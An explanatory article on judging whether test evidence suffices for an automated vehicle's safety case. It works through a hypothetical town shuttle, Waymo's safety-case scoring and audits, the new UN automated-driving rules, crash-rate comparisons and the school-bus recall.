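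| Conditions | Supervised trial only, with a trained attendant who can brake. No running on wet nights or in snow. At most 200 encounters a day. No change to the configuration, which we must confirm before the trial starts. |
| What would reopen it | Any change to the configuration, the simulator or a crossing; any failure to give way; any disagreement between simulator and shuttle; an answer to an open doubt. |

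The figure of 1 in 400 describes the simulator, not the real service. At 1 in 20, a full service with 2,000 encounters a day could have 100 failures daily. Even the trial could have ten a day for the attendant to prevent, so the trial needs a separate claim about how quickly the attendant notices and brakes.

The last field is easy to neglect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends summarising a robot's evidence with the changes and observations that would require new validation. An engineer who replaces a camera on the shuttle can then see from the statement that its conclusion no longer applies. If the statement contained only "1,200 tests passed", the engineer might assume that the conclusion still applied.

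### Choosing what to do next

The developer can test further, narrow the claim or add safeguards.

Further testing is the only choice that could support the original claim unchanged. The developer could stage 30 provoked failures on the track and, if the simulator reproduces all of them, run about 4,170 simulated encounters without a failure. The supervised trial would provide more direct evidence, because it uses real pedestrians at the town's crossings. At 200 encounters a day, it would reach 2,995 in 15 days. The developer would have to count an encounter as a failure whenever the attendant braked first. The weather over those 15 days also may not match the year's mix. The trial excludes wet nights, so it can't support a claim that includes them. Before running it on wet nights, the developer would have to show on the track that the shuttle detects pedestrians in the dark and rain.

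Narrowing the claim to exclude wet nights would remove the worst known limitation and improve the cautious bound for the simulator from 1 in 127 to about 1 in 227. But the bound from the track would stay near 1 in 20, so the evidence would still fall far short of showing that the narrower claim's limit is met. The narrower claim would need nearly as much new testing as the original, as well as evidence that staff can reliably withdraw the shuttle when it rains after dark.

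An added safeguard could make the shuttle safer straight away. If it slowed to 15 km/h before every crossing, reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 6 m/s², it would stop in under 3 metres instead of just over 8. This would probably reduce the number of failures and the harm they cause, except where the shuttle fails to detect the pedestrian at all. It would also change the configuration, so the developer would have to repeat the simulated and track encounters at the new speed. The photographs would still count because the detector would be the same.

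## Reviewing a statement of sufficiency

The shuttle's developer sends its statement to an independent assessor, because the town wants to know whether the supervised trial can start.

Finding the argument can take up most of a reviewer's time. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that an air traffic control safety case may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers with that much to read may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning. The GSN standard uses a four-stage review that Kelly proposed in 2007. The reviewer confirms that they understand the argument, checks the notation, checks that the author has explained enough for the argument to be judged, and then tries to defeat it. This order is sensible, but a reviewer who runs short of time will skip the last stage, which is the most likely to find a serious fault.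 Following one important claim all the way to the raw data is safer than skimming the whole safety case.

### Five steps for one claim

The assessor reads the claim before opening the test reports. The shuttle's statement has two claims. The developer concedes that the evidence doesn't support the original limit of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. The evidence does support the weaker claim of at most about 1 failure in 20 encounters on the track. But the town is deciding whether the shuttle and its attendant together are safe enough for 200 encounters a day. Neither claim covers this, and the statement mentions the attendant only as a condition of the trial. A reviewer who began with the evidence might find the 60 track encounters in good order and approve the trial without noticing this gap.

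Next, the assessor writes down what evidence the trial would need. Suppose the town wants the shuttle and attendant together to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the shuttle alone fails in 1 encounter in 20, the attendant must prevent 98% of those failures, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. By the zero-failure formula, to show this at 95% confidence, the attendant must brake in time in all of 149 staged failures. The 1 in 20 figure also has 95% confidence, so we can be only 90% confident that both figures hold. The staged failures should surprise the attendant, because someone who expects a failure at every crossing will be more alert than someone who has sat through a hundred uneventful ones.

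The assessor then opens the statement and compares it with the list.

| Evidence the assessor expected | What the statement cites |
| --- | --- |
| How often the shuttle fails among real pedestrians | A track figure, from a dummy that can't react |
| How often the attendant brakes in time | Nothing |
| Whether the attendant is still alert at the end of a shift | Nothing |
| Encounters with several pedestrians | Three records that don't give the number of pedestrians |
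| Braking with worn pads, detection with a dirty camera | Nothing, although the original claim lasts 12 months |
| Proof of the configuration | A release number |

Writing the list first matters because an assessor who has already read the test report can easily assume that the claim needed only what the report contains. The comparison can also show the assessor what the list omitted, such as the 20,000 photographs, which are the reason the trial excludes wet nights.

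A published safety case can help complete the list. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes checking an argument against cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. This should catch common omissions, but it won't catch hazards peculiar to this town, so the assessor should write their own list before consulting anyone else's.

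The fourth step is to trace one record to its raw data. The weaker claim depends on the 60 track encounters, so the assessor picks one at random and asks for the position log, the video and the shuttle's own log. Suppose the report lists the shuttle's distance from the dummy as 1.6 metres, a clear success. The position log shows that the track's equipment measured this distance from an antenna in the middle of the shuttle's roof. The shuttle is 2 metres wide, so its side passed 0.6 metres from the dummy, which is a failure under the claim's definition. The equipment measured all 60 encounters in the same way, so the developer has to recalculate every result.

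Tracing a single encounter is a good way to find mistakes like this, which affect the whole record, but it can easily miss isolated ones. If 3 of the 60 results were wrong for unrelated reasons, tracing one encounter at random would have only a 5% chance of finding an error, and the assessor would have to trace 38 for a 95% chance. With only 60 encounters, it makes sense to check them all.

The assessor should also trace in the other direction, from entries in the raw log to the report, because starting from the report cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. The under-reporting that the American road safety regulator suspects at Tesla is a similar problem, since checking the reported crashes would not reveal the missing ones.

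Raw data can be hard to get. *In the Driver's Seat*, the interview study of testers at several companies, reports that one engineer had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions, where data restrictions may require local data centres. The shuttle's assessor should therefore ask for access to the raw data early. Another engineer said that a model can behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on the vehicle's computer, so the assessor should also check whether the detector that scored the 20,000 photographs was the converted version.

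Finally, the assessor assumes every record is accurate and tries to describe a shuttle that would produce the same records and still be dangerous. One such shuttle would stop for the first pedestrian but set off before a second, walking close behind, had cleared the crossing. If every test had only one pedestrian, this shuttle would complete all 1,260 encounters without a failure and get the same score on the photographs. If 1 real encounter in 50 has a second pedestrian close behind, and the shuttle fails in a tenth of those, it fails in 1 encounter in 500 from this cause alone, twice the original limit. The developer can rule out this fault with a few dozen runs that include a second pedestrian, but nobody would have asked for those runs based on the report.

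After these five steps, the assessor has enough to advise the town not to start the trial yet. The most urgent gap is in the evidence about the attendant's performance, which the developer could test on the track within a few weeks.

### How testers decide they have enough

A reviewer should also find out why the testing stopped. *In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews of about an hour each with nine practitioners from different companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. They had worked on automated driving for 2 to 12 years, most of them at large companies.

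None of the practitioners described a single rule for deciding that testing was sufficient. One compared results with requirements set before the test campaign, and two used measures of performance and coverage to see whether they needed more tests. Two relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear. Two others said that time and resources influenced how much testing they did. One had organised evidence in a GSN diagram but still found it hard to define "safe enough" at the top of the diagram. None reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria.

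Two of them also used a criterion that the researchers call data saturation. The team stops collecting driving data when it has enough and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected over the accumulated distance. This is a reasonable check on whether a measurement has settled, but a settled result can still be too weak or too poor. The shuttle's record stayed at zero failures for all 1,200 encounters, yet a shuttle with a failure rate exactly at the limit would produce the same record 30% of the time.

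The study is small, and the researchers already knew or had worked with the companies or contacts of seven of the nine practitioners. They relied on interviews and did not observe testing or inspect test records. It would be wrong to conclude that a third of the industry lets the budget decide when to stop testing. The interviews do suggest asking the shuttle's testers why they stopped at 1,200. If they answer "the plan called for 1,200", the assessor can check the plan and its date. An answer like "we had the simulator until Friday" would mean that the number was chosen without regard to the claim.

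### Waymo's scores for claims and evidence

An assessor who has to review hundreds of claims needs a way to record the results consistently. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose a scoring method that Waymo's safety researchers developed, and Schnelle and colleagues published it through the engineering body SAE in April 2026. It asks separate questions about a claim and about the evidence beneath it:

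- Procedural support is about whether the company has formally specified the process that the claim relies on.
- Implementation support is about whether the company can demonstrate that people applied that process.
- Evidence status is about the condition of each piece of evidence, which assessors judge independently of how well it supports a claim.

The shuttle shows why it helps to keep these separate. The scores below use an invented scale from 0 (nothing) to 3 (complete). Evidence status covers whether the record exists, is current and identifies the configuration. Suppose the developer has written procedures for withdrawing the shuttle in snow and for running the simulator.

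| Claim | Procedural support | Implementation support | Evidence status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff withdraw the shuttle safely when it snows | 3: approved procedure | 0: nobody has tried it | 0: no record |
| The shuttle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3: approved test procedure | 2: logs for 1,200 runs, but no count of runs started | 1: report names only the release |

Averaging the scores would give 1 for the snow claim and 2 for the crossing claim. The separate scores are more useful because they show that the developer needs to hold a snow drill for the first claim and match the checksums for the second.

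Suppose the developer matches the checksums and proves that it started exactly 1,200 runs. The crossing claim then scores 3 in every column. The evidence still supports only a rate of 1 failure in 400 runs in the simulator, and nobody knows how well that result applies on the street. A perfect score on this scale would show that the developer followed its plan and kept good records, but not that the plan was enough to establish the claim. To judge whether it was enough, the assessor would need a fourth column comparing the result with the acceptance threshold.

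Schnelle and colleagues describe their method as "not conclusive on its own" and as a starting point for a broader assessment of the case's credibility. Waymo's broader approach also examines the argument from the top down. Schnelle and colleagues intend the scores mainly for internal decisions about what to improve. This seems the right use for them, because a team looking for its own weak spots has a reason to score itself harshly, but would have a reason to be generous if a regulator required a minimum score.

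### What TÜV SÜD audited

Outside auditors can reduce that conflict of interest. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had completed audits of Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. The audits took several months.

For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policy documents on managing and assessing its safety case, from writing claims and identifying evidence to putting the case into use. They also interviewed staff several times to check that people applied the policies consistently. Waymo reports that the programme followed all the guidance in a recent best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The best practice is probably SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated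 Vehicles* (2025), which gives principles, criteria and examples for finding gaps and evaluating uncertainty in a safety case.

The auditors reviewed the remote assistance programme, whose staff give a vehicle extra information when it meets something unusual, while the vehicle stays in control. They looked at training and working practices, spent several days on site, and compared the programme with another AVSC best practice.

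These audits address procedural and implementation support. Waymo doesn't mention auditors rerunning tests, recalculating collision rates or judging whether the acceptance thresholds were strict enough, so citing the audit as independent confirmation that the vehicles are safe would be a mistake. The audit is better evidence that Waymo's safety case is more than a document written for outsiders, because auditors interviewed the people who are supposed to use it. If a similar audit of the shuttle's developer went well, the assessor could reasonably spend less time checking document control and more on the raw data, but would still have to ask for evidence about the attendant.

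### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used the rules to write prompts. Each rule covers a criterion, the problems that can arise and possible remedies. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then reviewed assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

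Most of the models reviewed relatively well. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models also invented problems and gave advice too general to help the people writing the cases. Yu and colleagues concluded that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

All four models are now well behind the best available, so the experiment probably understates what a current model can do. Using newer models would not fix the scoring, however. The numerical scores rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and a review could do well on all three while missing the one fault that matters. A better test for the shuttle would be to delete the sentence about the 30 missed wet-night photographs, or change the number of wet-night runs from 6 to 60, and check whether the model's review identifies the fault.

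The model also needs more than the safety case. From that alone, it could detect that no claim covers the attendant, but not that the track's equipment measured from the middle of the roof. Software with access to the logs could recalculate every encounter, which is tedious for people and probably the task where automation would help most. The developer and the assessor should avoid relying on the same model, because it may miss the same problem when writing the case and when reviewing it.

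### What the UN rules ask of the case and its assessor

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and a documented safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech notes that the relevant authority can review the case. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026), and vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. The rules on scenario coverage and simulator credibility, described earlier, add detail to these requirements.

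The two texts differ in how they take effect.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Route to the road | An authority approves the vehicle, and other participating countries recognise the approval | Countries may put the text into their own law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Countries can still object | Established, but without direct effect on manufacturers |
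| Earliest entry into force | About 30 January 2027 | Depends on each country |

The regulation will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted, according to the formal United Nations notice, and the six-month period for objections, described earlier, began only on 30 July. UN News had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month. The global text had a shorter process. Adoption establishes it formally, and countries may then incorporate it into domestic law, as Connected Automated Driving explained before the vote. Countries may also add to it. China told the forum's working party on automated vehicles in January that its national regulation builds on the draft with additional, more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

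Both texts give the assessor wide discretion because they rely more on the safety case than on pass/fail tests. An assessor can therefore question a manufacturer's reasoning in a way that a fixed test would not allow. But two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient decision would also apply in other countries.

The competence of the approving authority is therefore important. The draft regulation has a paragraph on this, and UNECE's meeting records show that Switzerland asked whether the paragraph also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals. This spares small countries from building a full team of experts, but a receiving country may have nobody who can tell whether the original review was adequate.

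Some definitions may still change. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts met in May and discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the question in July. The draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, so manufacturers can't ignore animals in the meantime. But a change to the definition could alter which encounters a safety case has to count.

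GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the guidance will help interpret the requirements, advise on evidence and harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. In May, some countries and regions wanted to finish the guidance early, while others worried that a new timetable would disrupt national consultations. In September, the working party asked for a revised draft to go to the forum for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027.

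If few countries object, Regulation 185 will enter into force several weeks before the forum can adopt the guidance. An assessor who receives a safety case in February will have only a draft of the guidance, and should record which version they used and any requirements they added.

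## Checking the statement against operating experience

Suppose the developer fills the gaps the assessor found, completes the supervised trial and puts the shuttle into full service under the original claim. The shuttle now has 14,000 real encounters a week, more than four times as many as the simulator test required. These encounters are a useful check on the claim only if the developer decided beforehand what to count and what count would mean the claim was wrong.

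### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to link the safety case to events on the road. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an indicator has a measure, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measure crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The shuttle's punctuality can also be measured, but it isn't a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

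The developer could use these two indicators for the shuttle:

| | Failures to give way | Unlisted encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The shuttle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | At most 1.5% of encounters fit no type on the scenario list |
| Weekly number if the claim is only just true | 14 | 210 |
| Trigger | 21 in a week | 250 in a week |
| Action | Put attendants back on board, limit the service to 200 encounters a day and reopen the claim | Reconstruct the new encounters in the simulator, and put attendants back on board if the shuttle fails in any of them |

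The second indicator checks the evidence rather than the shuttle. It could reveal, before anyone gets hurt, that the scenario list has become out of date.

The triggers are higher than the expected numbers because weekly counts vary by chance. A shuttle exactly at its limit has 21 or more failures in about 5% of weeks, so the developer should expect two or three false alarms a year. A shuttle with twice the permitted failure rate reaches the trigger in about 93% of weeks. UL 4600 treats a breach as proof that the claim is false, which is too strong for a count that varies by chance. It is still sensible to act as if the claim is false until someone has investigated.

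A claim can also be false without any breach. The shuttle described earlier fails in 1 in 1,800 encounters by day and 1 in 200 by night. It averages 14 failures a week and would seldom reach the trigger. The developer could add a trigger of four failures in a week's 1,400 night encounters, which this shuttle would reach in about 92% of weeks. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) also warns that an indicator based on data collected over time may stay within its threshold for a long time before crossing it.

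The shuttle's own log is a poor source for the first indicator, because a shuttle that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't record that it failed to give way. Cameras at the crossings would be better, especially if the people reviewing the footage don't work for the developer.

### Crash rates so far

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison that the company cites, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

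Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The results below have not themselves been peer reviewed.

| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
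| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts. The calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the intervals are a little too narrow.

To make the comparison fair, Waymo limits the benchmark to police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of crashes with any injury to the police, which raises the benchmark for those crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion would still hold, but the benefit would be smaller.

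The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. This figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and the Poisson method gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. The result varied widely between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

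IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. This support is useful because people outside the company decided which crashes to count. But both analyses rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so any error in those data would affect both.

The data support some claims much better than others:

| Claim | What the data show |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver where it operates | Strong support, on surface streets |
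| It has fewer fatal crashes | Too few miles. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in RAND's calculation |
| Its current release is as safe as the fleet's average | Little support, because the figures combine many releases |
| It is safer than a sober, attentive driver | No direct support, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive |
| It is equally safe on freeways or in snow | No support. Waymo has few freeway miles, and its cities get little snow |
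| Other companies' vehicles are as safe | No support without their mileage |

For a safety case, the most important limitation of the figures is how little they show about a single release. At the fleet's average rate, a release would have three or four injury crashes in 5 million miles. A release twice as dangerous would have about seven, and the two results are hard to tell apart. Waymo accepts that the crash data don't determine whether a release is safe enough. It decides this beforehand, through its readiness process and safety case, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process works.

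Even this check may become difficult. Teoh and colleagues had to interpret written accounts of the crashes by hand, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. American companies must report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, but this comparison can't show whether crashes are rarer.

### Where the evidence fell short

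In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to an IIHS analysis in EV Design & Manufacturing's *Automation won't prevent most crashes*, the automated system struggled to identify Herzberg at the side of the road, then didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to make the right manoeuvre to avoid her. Evidence that the system could detect pedestrians would therefore have covered only part of what it needed to do, and the shuttle's 20,000 photographs have the same limitation.

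Waymo's trouble with school buses is a better-documented example of a fix that needed more evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes the defect. A vehicle would stop, or begin to stop, and then move off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

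Waymo updated the software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers in these situations. In December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

The violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026), and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA (2026) had identified occurred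 after the date of the fix.

This shows that the fix didn't eliminate the problem, although the rate may have fallen, since the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. The evidence for the repair was insufficient, because the repair changed the configuration and so needed its own tests. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the repaired vehicles illegally pass at most 1 in 1,000 stopped buses would take 2,995 correct stops, with a realistic mix of buses and signals. By March 2026 Waymo was working with the Austin district on tests with real buses to learn more about their lights, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), which suggests that Waymo still had questions about how buses signal.

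Nobody outside Waymo can check its comparison with human drivers either. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district counted thousands of violations in the school year, most of them by human drivers. But human drivers encounter far more school buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The shuttle's town should likewise have its own way of counting failures.

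One of the Austin incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. This comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

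The agency has not yet determined a probable cause, although School Bus Fleet's headline attributes the incident to human error. The engineer Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Even so, the incident shows that evidence about the driving software alone can't support a claim about a service that also relies on remote staff. Waymo's remote assistance programme had recently passed an outside audit, but an audit of training and procedures doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers. A developer could measure this by regularly showing agents recorded scenes with known answers, and could use the error rate as another safety performance indicator.

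The January incident would not appear in the crash statistics, because there was no crash. A vehicle can therefore have an excellent injury record and still behave in a way that a regulator won't accept. Koopman (2024) argues that a lower average risk than human driving is not enough for safety. Developers also have to consider who bears the risk, whether the vehicle drives negligently, and whether it has any behaviour that would justify a recall.

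### Learning on public roads

If service reveals problems that approval missed, the public bears some of the risk of finding them. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European regulation has made this arrangement permanent. The 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles had to deal with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory, partly because that behaviour emerges from interactions with other road users.

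In Eriksson's account, the regulation responds in three ways. It uses the ODD to limit where and when the vehicle may drive. It tests the whole system's behaviour in scenarios rather than examining how each component works. It also relies more on road tests and monitoring after sale, so the boundary between testing and deployment disappears. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after launch, with the public as subjects in an unending experiment.

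Eriksson seems right about the uncertainty. It is hard to avoid, because the town's shuttles would have to run for about 820 years without a death to show that they meet the EU's indicative figure. A regulator who insisted on resolving it before approval would in practice ban the technology. But this doesn't answer Eriksson's concern about the public, since pedestrians who meet a shuttle at a crossing, unlike its passengers, haven't chosen to be involved.

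Supporters of earlier deployment argue that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, compared with waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that earlier introduction could prevent more harm. However, it assumes that the vehicles are already somewhat safer, and a developer can't be sure of that before launch. The people the vehicles save may also not be the people they injure.

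The case for monitored, staged deployment is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to be certain at the start. Favarò and colleagues describe safety at Waymo partly as "continuous confidence growth", which goes on after a release enters service. Starting small also means fewer failures before the service can be stopped. Suppose the shuttle's true failure rate is 1 in 200, five times the limit, and the town takes three days to stop the service after a trigger. In those three days, the shuttle would fail 30 times at 2,000 encounters a day, but only 3 times at 200 a day.

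Starting small also makes learning ten times slower, and the service might expand before it has encountered a rare situation, such as the arrival of the Christmas market.

Regulators can also make some of this learning happen before launch. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test with a range of real school buses would be an obvious candidate. Such tests help only with problems that someone has already noticed, so they reduce the need for monitoring but don't replace it.

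Monitoring protects the public only if someone has the authority to act on the results. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Axios reports that Waymo declined Austin's request in December 2025 because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The company may have had good evidence, but the district had no indicator with an agreed trigger to settle the disagreement. For the shuttle, the town should write the triggers and the resulting actions into the operating permit before the service starts, and keep its own power to suspend the service.
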